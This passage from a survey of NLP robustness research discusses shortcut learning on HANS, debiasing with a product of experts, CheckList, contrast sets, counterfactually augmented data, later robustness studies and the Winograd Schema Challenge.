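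McCoy and colleagues attribute much of this failure to MultiNLI. Other research had found that the same version of BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires some distinction between subjects and objects. Yet BERT scored 0% on the swapped sentences. It probably had the grammatical information, but training on MultiNLI hadn't taught it to use that information for inference. BERT's rapid improvement with new examples supports this.

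SPINN's results suggest that the model matters too. It was trained on the same data as ESIM but did better on the non-entailed subsequence and constituent items, so MultiNLI must contain some evidence against the shortcuts that a suitable model can use. This is weak support, because SPINN's best score on these items was only 11% and it was given the grammatical analysis as input. BERT's advantage is also hard to attribute to its design, because it had been trained on far more text than the others before MultiNLI.

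The evidence that training data explains the failures is stronger for BERT than for decomposable attention. No training data could be enough for the latter model, because it doesn't receive the word order that many of the items depend on.

### Whether the test is fair

If MultiNLI's examples don't determine which rule is correct, HANS may be an unfair test. In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) formally define fairness for tasks that a system can solve by combining small steps along a tree, as in arithmetic or logic. A training set is fair if a simple learner can use it to solve the whole task perfectly. During training, this learner is given the tree and the result of every step, and it memorises each operation's output for each input.

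Their smallest example has sentences of the form "A implies B", in which B is either negated or left unchanged. A and B can each be true or false, which gives eight sentences. Four of them are enough for a fair training set if "implies" appears with all four combinations of true and false, and if B takes both values when it is negated and when it is left unchanged. The other four sentences can then serve as the test, because every step in them has appeared in training. If negation never appeared with "false" in training, the data would not determine its result, and no learner could be blamed for getting it wrong.

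Geiger and colleagues applied this to artificial NLI sentences containing "every", "some", "no" and "not". The standard neural networks failed to generalise as required, although the data was provably sufficient. Only networks designed to process matching parts of the premise and hypothesis together did well, though they also made errors. Inadequate data therefore can't explain every failure, at least for the kinds of network they tested.

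No one can apply the definition directly to MultiNLI, because there is no complete list of the steps involved in understanding English. The control on verbs in HANS guards against one kind of unfairness, but a few hundred ambiguous counterexamples provide little evidence about how word order affects inference. HANS is therefore a poor test of what BERT could learn, though it is still a good test of what BERT did learn from MultiNLI. Anyone using the trained model would encounter its errors whether or not the training had been fair.

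### One hundred copies of BERT

The 2019 results came from one training run per model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. Each run started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of the examples on average. Their scores ranged from 5% to 55% on the non-entailed overlap items in HANS but were reasonably consistent on its other five parts. Among those overlap items, scores on subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66%.

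BERT's 0% on swaps in the original study was therefore partly luck, and another run could have given a much higher figure. The broader conclusion holds up better, since even the best of the 100 models was barely above chance on the non-entailed overlap items. But a difference of 14 or 15 points between two types of model on these items, such as BERT's lead over SPINN and ESIM in the original study, means little when each has been trained only once.

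The models had also settled on different solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes an analysis by Juneja and colleagues of the loss landscape, which gives a model's error for every possible setting of its weights. The models lay in two separate low-error regions, or basins, and this split was essentially the same as the one between models that did relatively well on the overlap items and models that failed badly.

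McCoy, Min and Linzen think that a network with few built-in biases is equally likely to learn any of many such solutions, and that more consistent results may require models with stronger biases. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call the general problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Several rules can fit the training data and produce the same score on an ordinary test, so which one a model has learned becomes apparent only when the data changes.

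The variation among the 100 BERT models bears on the dispute about fairness. If MultiNLI had given BERT clear evidence about word order, the models should have treated word order consistently, just as they gave the same answers on most MultiNLI examples. Instead, small random differences during training determined which rule each model learned.

### Product of experts

Adding counterexamples to the training data works only if someone can write them. An alternative is to keep the data and change the training so that the model gains less from a shortcut. One such method is a product of experts.

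Researchers first train a deliberately limited model that has access only to the suspected shortcut, for example the amount of word overlap. They then train the main model in combination with it. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) gives the combined prediction as

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(\log p + \log b)$$

Here *p* is the main model's set of probabilities for the labels and *b* is the limited model's. The formula multiplies the two probabilities for each label, then rescales the products to add up to 1. Training adjusts the main model to make the combined prediction correct. Afterwards, researchers use the main model alone.

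Suppose high overlap leads the limited model to give "entailment" a probability of 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each. If the main model gives all three labels equal probability, the combined prediction for "entailment" is also 0.8. When "entailment" is correct, the main model has little left to learn from the example. When "neutral" is correct, the main model has to give it a probability of about 0.82, with the rest divided equally, to bring the combined prediction up to 0.5. The counterexamples therefore influence the main model much more than the pairs that the shortcut labels correctly.

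The mathematical justification assumes that, once the label is known, the shortcut's features are independent of everything else in the example. This is doubtful for word overlap, which also depends on the length and structure of the sentences.

Researchers also need to know what to put in the limited model. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) avoids this requirement by training a weak learner on the ordinary data without specifying any shortcut. The main model then learns from the weak learner's errors. The method depends on the weak learner picking up the shortcuts that matter.

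### Finding and testing shortcuts automatically

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had GPT-4o propose the shortcuts. It read MultiNLI examples without their labels and wrote possible patterns as short pieces of code, such as a test for whether more than half of the words overlap. A program then checked which patterns predicted a label in one part of the data and again in another. Ten patterns passed, including three versions of word overlap.

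GPT-4o then edited examples to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label, and the researchers measured whether the tested model became less confident in the label the pattern suggested. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six, and both relied on all three overlap patterns. These edits provide the evidence that HANS alone can't, because they change the overlap itself. However, an edit can also change other things, and a human reviewer found that the original label clearly still applied in only 45 of 50 NLI edits.

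In the data, "always" or "every" in the premise combined with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis strongly predicted contradiction, but the researchers found no significant sign that either model used this pattern. The test had only 27 usable edited examples, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

Ravuru and Srivastava trained each model three times and tested it on HANS. The smaller BERT, trained in the ordinary way on MultiNLI, averaged 9.5% on the non-entailed overlap items, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points across the runs, so it still learned the shortcut in 2026. RoBERTa averaged 80.5% on the same items but only 30.2% on the non-entailed subsequence items.

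With a product of experts built from the discovered patterns, BERT's results on the non-entailed items improved.

| Non-entailed items | Ordinary BERT | With product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 9.5 | 54.3 |
| Subsequence | 1.4 | 15.3 |
| Constituent | 5.3 | 29.0 |

BERT still scored above 97% on the entailed items, so it had not simply become less likely to answer "entailment" in general. Another method shows why this check is necessary. Erasing the patterns from RoBERTa's internal representations raised the non-entailed overlap score to 94.9% but lowered accuracy on entailed items to 59.0%, and the overall HANS score fell.

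The product of experts produced real but limited gains. They varied widely, with a standard deviation of 18.9 points on the overlap items across only three runs. BERT was still far below chance on the other two groups, and its accuracy on SNLI stayed at about 80%. The method also used overlap patterns to build the limited model, so HANS tested the same weakness the method was meant to reduce.

Higher HANS scores and less reliance on the patterns don't always go together. Retraining only BERT's final layer reduced the effect of removing the patterns by 62%, compared with 52% for the product of experts, but brought no worthwhile gain on HANS. An improvement on one challenge set is not enough to show that a model has stopped using a shortcut.

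### Word order and nested clauses since 2025

Similar failures still occur in embedding models, which convert a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can search for other texts with similar meanings. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested them with a sentence *a*, a paraphrase *p* and a distractor *d* that shares many of the sentence's words but differs in meaning. A model succeeds if the sentence and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor:

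$$\text{dist}(a, p) < \min\{\text{dist}(a, d),\ \text{dist}(p, d)\}$$

Two recent embedding models, from the Qwen3 and KaLM families, were almost perfect when the distractor named a different person, place or thing. They did much worse when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did something to whom. The changes in relation resemble HANS's subject-object swaps. But this test measures distances between sentences, and a model that places two sentences close together may still be able to tell them apart when asked about them.

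In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 direct questions about sentence structure. The sentences have up to six clauses nested inside one another. For example, a model might have to say what the cat did in "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed".

They tested a shortcut based on plausibility rather than word overlap. A model might answer that the dog chased the cat because dogs often chase cats, without working out the grammar. For comparison, the researchers made equally nested sentences that give the usual actions to the wrong characters, so that a mailman might seat a waiter. A model that relied only on the grammar should do equally well on both kinds of sentence.

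When the models did not reason step by step, their average accuracy was about 80% on sentences with one nested clause and between 24% and 52% on sentences with six. From the third level of nesting onwards, they did better on plausible sentences than on implausible ones. The gap was largest on simple questions about who did what. At the deepest level, Claude answered 80.9% of these correctly for plausible sentences and 43.0% for implausible ones.

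Some of the gap may come from differences between the two sets of sentences. GPT-4 wrote the plausible ones, while a program made the implausible ones by swapping verbs, which produced strings such as "the train pedaled past whistled at taxied". The human comparison doesn't help much because only three people read each of eight sentences. Their accuracy on plausible sentences fell to 39% at the third level and rose to 72% at the fourth, and they were not consistently more accurate on plausible sentences than on implausible ones.

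Reasoning before answering removed most of Claude's gap on the simple questions, raising its scores at the deepest level to 94.6% and 91.9%. On questions that required counting the characters or following a chain of clauses, it still scored higher on plausible sentences (84.1% to 71.0%).

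## CheckList and contrast sets: testing groups of related inputs

HANS and the stress tests each look for a few suspected weaknesses in one task. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) proposed CheckList, a general procedure for finding a model's weaknesses on any language task. It borrows from software engineering, where testers often check a program's outputs without looking at its code. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits to a benchmark's test items. Both methods compare a model's answers across related inputs, which can reveal a shortcut that a single answer would not.

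### The CheckList grid

A CheckList is a grid with columns for three types of test and rows for capabilities such as vocabulary, negation, names, the order of events and tolerance of typos. The tester fills in whichever cells make sense for the task. The examples below are from sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers. To test negation, Ribeiro and colleagues wrote the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", and a program filled it with every combination of words from three lists. This produced sentences such as "I didn't love the food." The correct answer is always "negative", but Google's commercial sentiment system failed on 76.4% of the sentences.

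An invariance test changes a text in a way that shouldn't affect the answer. For example, the tester replaces "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline. The model fails if its answer changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1, so tiny shifts don't count. Google's system failed 20.8% of the tests that changed place names.

A directional expectation test changes a text in a way that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. If the tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet, the sentiment score shouldn't become more positive. When testers added phrases like this, Google's sentiment score rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases.

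Invariance and directional tests don't need labelled data, because they only compare the model's answers before and after the input is changed. Testers can run them on any real text they have, including text that differs from the benchmark's.

### What the tests found

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment analysis services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with BERT and RoBERTa models trained on film reviews. The table gives the percentage of test cases each system failed.

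| Change or example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place names changed | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Negative phrase added | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |

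The last row is the best evidence of a shortcut. A system that finds the word "awful" and ignores the "wasn't" after it will label every such sentence negative, and four of the five systems nearly always failed this test. Averaging the failure rates would not measure a system's overall quality, because the researchers chose to publish tests with high failure rates.

BERT failed on 94.6% of neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", and RoBERTa failed on 81.8%, because their training data had only positive and negative labels.

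The failures on negation are harder to dismiss. BERT was 91.5% accurate and RoBERTa 93.9% on the real film reviews that contained a negation, although both failed some of the simple negation tests. Other words in a review probably reveal its sentiment, so a model can often classify the review correctly without handling the negation. The short template sentences don't contain those extra clues.

Templates can also show which detail of a sentence influences the answer. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a BERT model trained on SQuAD sentences such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is", followed by "Who is a doctor?" The model wrongly gave the man's name 89.1% of the time when he was not the doctor, but wrongly gave the woman's name only 3.2% of the time when she was not. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", the error rates were 4.0% for the man and 60.5% for the woman. The grammar was the same throughout,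 so the model was relying on an association between gender and occupation.

### Two tests are better than one

The researchers also tested models that decide whether two questions on the website Quora mean the same thing. BERT scored 91.1% on the benchmark, Quora Question Pairs (QQP). In one CheckList test, the two questions differ in meaning because one contains "not", as in "How can I become a person who is not biased?" and "How can I become a biased person?" BERT got 18.6% of these pairs wrong, which looks fairly good.

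In another test, one question replaces a word with "not" and its antonym, so the meaning stays the same, as in "How can I become a positive person?" and "How can I become a person who is not negative?" BERT failed on 81.6% of these pairs. It answered "same" at nearly the same rate in both tests, for 18.6% of pairs in the first and 18.4% in the second. It apparently took a "not" in one question as a sign of difference and paid little attention to the rest. Someone who ran only the first test would have concluded that BERT handled negation reasonably well.

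### Whether CheckList helps testers

Using CheckList, the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service in the table found many bugs it had not known about. The team already had its own benchmarks for difficulties such as negation and emojis, and it regularly added examples from customers' complaints. In about five hours with Ribeiro and colleagues, it thought of about 30 tests and ran about 20. Some were new to the researchers too, including tests of hashtags like "#IHateYou" and implicit negation like "I wish it was good".

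This was a single session without a comparison group. In a second study, 18 people with experience in language processing had two hours to test the BERT model for QQP. They were split into three equal groups. One group had no guidance, another had a list of capabilities, and the third also had the templates and tools for filling them in. The table gives averages per person. Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found from 1 to 5, and the last row counts those rated 3 or more.

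| | No guidance | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

People with the full set of tools found almost three times as many bugs as those with no guidance. Most of the improvement came with the list of capabilities alone, so reminding people what to test apparently mattered more than helping them write examples. With six people per group, the small difference between the two assisted groups could easily be due to chance. The severity ratings don't seem to have been self-serving, because someone who had written none of the tests gave nearly identical ratings.

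Passing a CheckList test doesn't prove that a model has the ability it tests. All three commercial systems correctly treated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this shows only that the systems aren't unfair enough to fail a very simple test, not that they are fair.

### Contrast sets and the local decision boundary

CheckList's templates produce simple sentences that may look nothing like those in the benchmark. Gardner and colleagues wanted to stay close to the original test items while removing the shortcuts that worked on them. Each of their contrast sets consists of an ordinary test item and slightly edited versions of it, most of which have a different correct answer.

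The method's rationale is geometric. Imagine each possible input as a point on a map, with the correct label marked beside it. The decision boundary is where the correct label changes. If the writers of a dataset left parts of the map empty, a model can get every test item right with a much simpler boundary that passes through the gaps. Filling all the gaps is impossible, but researchers can examine the area around one test item. For an item *x*, Gardner and colleagues define the local decision boundary as

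$$\{(x', y') \mid d(x, x') < \epsilon\}$$

Here *x′* is an input close to *x*, *y′* is its correct label, *d* measures the distance between two inputs and *ε* is the largest distance that counts as close. A contrast set is a sample of these points. Nobody has a good formula for the distance between two sentences, so the experts decide what counts as a small edit.

In one reading comprehension item, a secret agent's assignment is "to stop the sinister Tung-Tze, armed with spy gadgets", and the question is who has the gadgets. The expert inserted "even though he is" before "armed", which changes the answer from the agent to Tung-Tze. In another item, the question is how often a man called Tom drinks. "Every other night" is a likely answer for the original passage, which describes him as a dissolute alcoholic, but not for the edited passage, in which he keeps very healthy habits.

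The editors were researchers who knew the dataset well, usually its creators. They first listed the phenomena that the dataset was supposed to test, then edited items to cover them. They did not check their edits against a model while they worked, because that would have produced a set aimed at one model's weaknesses. An edit usually took one to three minutes, so a thousand edits would take 17 to 50 hours. Sentences that needed a new grammatical analysis took longer, about 15 minutes each.

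Contrast sets change inputs in ways that change the correct answer, so they can catch a model that fails to react to a relevant change, a weakness that Jia and Liang called overstability. Adversarial attacks and CheckList's invariance tests leave the correct answer unchanged and can catch a model that reacts to an irrelevant change.

### Consistency

Consistency is the share of contrast sets in which a model answers every member correctly, including the original item. For *N* sets, it is

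$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(x') = y' \text{ for every } (x', y') \in C(x_i)\big]$$

where $\hat{y}(x')$ is the model's answer, $C(x_i)$ is the *i*-th set and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

Consistency, the share of pairs in which a model gets both members right, can distinguish models that have the same accuracy. Suppose there are 100 pairs of film reviews, each with a positive and a negative version. A model that uses only the film's genre, which the editor did not change, gives both reviews in a pair the same answer, so it gets exactly one of them right. Its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is 0%. A model that guesses at random also has an accuracy of about 50%, but its consistency is about 25%.

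Consistency is also lower than accuracy because it requires every answer in a set to be right, whether or not the model uses shortcuts. A model that is right 90% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get every answer right in 81% of pairs but only 59% of sets of five. This stricter scoring explains part of any gap between accuracy and consistency, and it means that comparisons of consistency between sets of different sizes mean little.

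### Ten datasets

Gardner and colleagues tested one strong model on each of ten datasets. The table gives scores on the original test and the edited items, using each dataset's usual metric, followed by consistency.

| Dataset and task | Edits per set | Original | Edited | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two photographs? | 2.1 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 1.0 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
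| MATRES: which event came first? | 1.7 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English: which word does a phrase belong to? | 1.0 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM: does an opinion support a claim? | 1.0 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP: questions with counting and arithmetic | 1.5 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref: questions about who a passage refers to | 1.7 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES: applying a passage to a new situation | 1.0 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
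| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 4.8 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO: how long or how often things happen | 1.0 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The models' scores fell on every dataset, by between 4.6 points on PERSPECTRUM and 25.7 on DROP. The edited items might have been harder, so the researchers tested one another on at least 100 original items and their edits from each of four datasets. The researchers' scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, compared with 9.6 for the models, by 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM (compared with 4.6), by 3.0 on ROPES (15.2) and by 6.8 on Quoref (15.1). Greater difficulty can therefore explain little of the models' drop on IMDb, but perhaps almost half of their drop on Quoref.

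On DROP, the model scored 67.5 on questions that the editors had made harder by adding reasoning steps, but only 47.3 on items where they had changed the order of events. In the original data, questions about the order of events usually followed the order of the passage, so a model could succeed by assuming that events happened in the order the text mentioned them.

The parsing result shows what measuring consistency adds. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". Going by the percentages, the parser was right on 97 of the 150 original sentences and 69 of the edited ones, but it got both sentences right in only 26 pairs and exactly one right in 114. Each edit changed which word was correct, and there were only two reasonable choices, so the parser apparently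 chose the same word both times in about three-quarters of the pairs. Gardner and colleagues suggest that it had a fixed preference for words such as "demanded" or "talks" and took little account of what followed "with".

They accept that contrast sets can only reveal failures. An expert writes only a few of an enormous number of possible edits, so a model that gets them all right may still fail on the next. They recommend writing contrast sets before a dataset is released, because sets written long afterward may be biased by what researchers have learned about existing models.

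### Training on edited examples

Edited items like those used to expose shortcuts in testing might also prevent them if added to the training data. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid workers to rewrite 2,440 IMDb film reviews so that the opposite label applied. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Counterfactually augmented data is a training set that includes such rewrites.

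In ordinary reviews, "romantic" tends to go with a positive label and "horror" with a negative one. The workers had no reason to change these words, so in the combined data each word appears about equally often with both labels and no longer predicts either. The table compares the accuracy of BERT and a support vector machine (SVM) on original and edited test reviews. The SVM here is a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word.

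| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 edited | 87.8 | 76.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

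Training on edited reviews alone made both models worse on the originals, as *Competency Problems* would predict when every edit reverses the label. Training on both kinds worked much better. A training set of 3,400 reviews, half original and half edited, lowered each model's score on original reviews by less than two points and raised scores on edited reviews by 9 points for BERT and 33 for the SVM.

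The gains on edited reviews are weak evidence that the models learned the task better. The training and test edits came from the same workers following the same instructions, and a BERT model distinguished edited reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy. The models may therefore have learned some of the editors' habits as well.

Tests on other kinds of text are more convincing. Kaushik and colleagues trained five types of model on either the mixed set or the same number of original reviews, then tested them on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. Models trained on the mixed set did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and BERT gained between 3.6 and 5.1 points.

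The benefit was less clear for natural language inference. Workers rewrote either the premise or the hypothesis of SNLI pairs to fit each of the other two labels. BERT trained on a mixed set of 8,300 pairs, most of them edited, scored 73.5% on ordinary SNLI, compared with 77.8% after training on as many ordinary pairs. Compared with that same ordinary training, the mixed set raised accuracy by 20 points on edited premises but only 3.5 on edited hypotheses. Training on SNLI's full half-million ordinary pairs gave 74.3% on edited hypotheses, compared with 69.6% for the mixed set, but only 54.3% on edited premises, 10 points below the mixed set. More ordinary data therefore didn't make up for the lack of edited premises.

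The editing removed clues from the hypotheses. A hypothesis-only model trained on all of SNLI scored 69.0% on ordinary items, but one trained on the mixed set scored 44.0%. Each hypothesis with edited premises now appeared with all three labels, so the hypothesis alone could not show which label was correct.

Small edits may also provide too little variety for training. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue that such edits produce simplistic changes, and they had a language model write looser rewrites instead. In some settings, training a sentiment classifier on these rewrites improved it more than training on manual edits did.

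### Older challenge sets and larger models

Most of these results come from BERT and models of a similar age. Gupta and colleagues checked which weaknesses remained by 2023. They collected 101 splits (pairs of a training set and a test set) from 177 papers on robustness. They then trained 19 models with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

All the models in the study are now old, and it left out much larger models and commercial systems. Its results therefore show how far models had improved since BERT, but not how 2026 models would perform. Comparing matched inputs can still expose weaknesses in later models. Madhusudan and colleagues did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using plausible and implausible nested sentences.

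Some of the old tests were no longer difficult. On 14 splits that test a model on a new source of text, at least one model scored above 90% on its ordinary test and lost no more than three points on the new text. Gupta and colleagues advise against using these splits to study robustness. For challenge sets, they considered only models that scored at least 85% on their ordinary test and reported the best score among them. In the table, a negative gap means the best model did better on the challenge set than on its ordinary test.

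| Challenge set | Best score | Gap from ordinary test |
|---|---|---|
| HANS: lexical overlap | 98.9 | −6.8 |
| Breaking NLI: one word replaced | 97.9 | −6.7 |
| IMDb contrast set: edited reviews | 95.7 | 0.3 |
| Kaushik and colleagues' edited IMDb reviews | 94.5 | 2.1 |
| MultiNLI's Hard subset | 88.4 | 3.0 |
| SNLI's Hard subset | 85.5 | 6.6 |
| Kaushik and colleagues' edited SNLI pairs | 82.9 | 9.2 |
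| BoolQ contrast set | 79.3 | 9.9 |
| Stress tests, lowest to highest | 76.8 to 90.6 | 14.4 to 0.9 |
| HANS: constituent | 71.2 | 21.1 |
| HANS: subsequence | 70.3 | 21.9 |
| PAWS-QQP: questions with scrambled words | 50.9 | 42.2 |

Sentiment models had become robust to these tests, but models for inference, reading comprehension and duplicate questions had not. Even the best model did little better on PAWS-QQP than guessing between two labels.

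The paper also lists 98.9% for HANS as a whole, which can't be right. HANS has three equal parts, so the best overall score can't exceed the average of the best scores on the parts, which is 80.1%. The appendix gives 98.95% for the lexical overlap part alone, from an 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained on SNLI. The 99.6% listed for the whole IMDb contrast set has the same problem, since the best scores on its two equal halves were 99.6% and 95.7%. The "all" rows seem to repeat the best result from any part.

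The difference matters because 98.9% would mean that models had overcome all three HANS shortcuts, when they had overcome only one. Half the items in each part are entailments, and BERT labeled nearly all of those correctly in 2019. If a model did the same, a score of 70% would mean it was right on only about 40% of the pairs where the shortcut fails.

Better training data seemed to help. Gupta and colleagues also trained the large T5 on WANLI, a newer inference dataset that they considered higher quality. The model scored only 78.3% on WANLI's own test, too low to be included in the table, but its accuracy did not drop noticeably on any part of HANS, on the edited SNLI pairs or on SNLI's Hard subset.

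### Attacks that change the answer

Gupta and colleagues also re-examined five programs that generate adversarial attacks. They used GPT-4 to judge whether the programs' edits to MultiNLI items changed the correct answer. It judged that they did about 40% of the time for three programs, and more often for a fourth. A model that changed its answer on those items may well have been right.

They therefore counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 judged that the correct answer had stayed the same and a separate detector failed to notice the edit. Under this rule, the success rate of the program TextFooler against the model GPT-2-XL fell from 94.9% to 6%. The drop was especially large because the detector had trained on TextFooler's own edits. GPT-4's judgements were also wrong in an estimated 10 to 20% of cases. The result still supports having experts write and label edits, as in contrast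 sets, despite the extra work.

### CheckList and consistency in 2023

All 19 models scored above 89% on the ordinary QQP test, but their average accuracy was much lower on 53 CheckList tests for the same task. The smallest OPT model averaged only 51%. An earlier version of the paper by Gupta and colleagues breaks down the CheckList results for five of the larger models. T5 did best, scoring at least 95% on 24 of the 53 tests and below 60% on eight. GPT-2-XL scored at least 95% on only 14 and below 60% on 19. On seven tests, which covered five capabilities, none of the 19 models exceeded 60%.

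Larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off and accuracy fell on some tests. On 20 of the 53 tests, accuracy in the OPT family dropped by at least 10 points for at least one step up in size. Two newer models with 13 billion parameters, LLaMA-2 and TüLU-2, did no better than T5.

Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, on the contrast sets. It had already been trained on ordinary examples from every dataset except CondaQA, and its prompts included eight worked examples. Its consistency was much higher than that of the 2020 models on ROPES, Quoref, MC-TACO and IMDb, but was still low on every dataset except IMDb. On BoolQ and DROP, consistency did not rise as much as scores on ordinary examples.

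Asking the model to reason step by step never improved consistency. Sampling several lines of reasoning and taking the most common answer helped only on MC-TACO and MATRES. These results may not apply to newer models trained specifically to reason.

The study compares consistency with accuracy on the original items alone, and consistency can never be higher. Some of the reported gap would therefore appear even if Flan-T5's errors were random. The comparison with 2020 avoids this problem because it uses consistency on the same sets for both years. The small gains on BoolQ and DROP are therefore better evidence that ordinary scores had improved faster than the abilities they were supposed to measure.

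## The Winograd Schema Challenge, WinoGrande and Adversarial NLI

In 2010, a decade before contrast sets, Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test built from pairs of similar sentences. He intended success on it to count as evidence of thinking. Language models reached about 90% on the test in 2019. Researchers then tried to make tests that would stay difficult for longer by selecting items that existing models got wrong.

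### Winograd schemas

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only one or two words and contain an ambiguous pronoun, which refers to something different in each. This is the standard example:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. The challenge is named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis discussed a similar pair, in which a city council refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence in one sentence and advocated it in the other.

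In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) offered schemas as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. They objected that a machine has to lie about itself to pass the Turing test and can use jokes and evasions to avoid answering questions. A schema has one correct answer, so marking it takes no expert judgement.

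The pairing guards against shortcuts. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A rule such as "choose whatever the sentence mentions first" gives the same answer for both sentences, so on average it is right half the time. Only a method that uses the changed word can do better.

But the changed word must not give away the answer by itself. Levesque and colleagues rejected a sentence in which women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant (or, with the word changed, carcinogenic), since pills can't be pregnant. They also rejected one in which a racecar zoomed by a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. They replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. They called a good schema "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistics from a large collection of text would reliably solve it.

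"The Winograd Schema Challenge" presents a strong claim, that anything able to answer a series of these questions is very probably thinking in the full sense that applies to people. It settles for the weaker claim that such a system would be behaving in a way that shows thinking when people do it. The paper predicts that a successful program will need commonsense knowledge of space, time, emotions and much else, but it doesn't rule out statistical methods.

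### From guessing to 90%

Ernest Davis wrote most of the schemas. He could write only about three an hour because few sentences sound natural with both words. The usual test set, WSC273, has only 273 sentences. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened to the challenge.

The challenge ran as a contest once, in 2016. The first round had 60 easier-to-collect pronoun problems, and the best of the six systems solved 35 of them (58%). Random guessing between two answers would do at least as well about one time in eight. The organisers awarded no prize and held no second round, according to NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge* page.

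Language models changed this within a few years. In the simplest method, a program replaces the pronoun with each candidate and chooses the version the model gives the higher probability.

| System | Year | WSC273 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules applied to web search results | 2018 | 57.1 |
| Several small language models combined | 2018 | 63.7 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 70.7 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on pronoun problems | May 2019 | 72.5 |
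| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | November 2019 | 90.1 |
| GPT-3, without fine-tuning | 2020 | 88.3 |
| People, in two studies | 2015 and 2019 | 92.1 and 96.5 |

### Explaining the scores

Some schemas weren't Google-proof. Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, found 37 sentences in WSC273 that a model could solve using word associations. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People talk about repairing roofs much more often than repairing trees. The largest GPT-2 model they tested scored 91.9% on these sentences and 65.7% on the rest.

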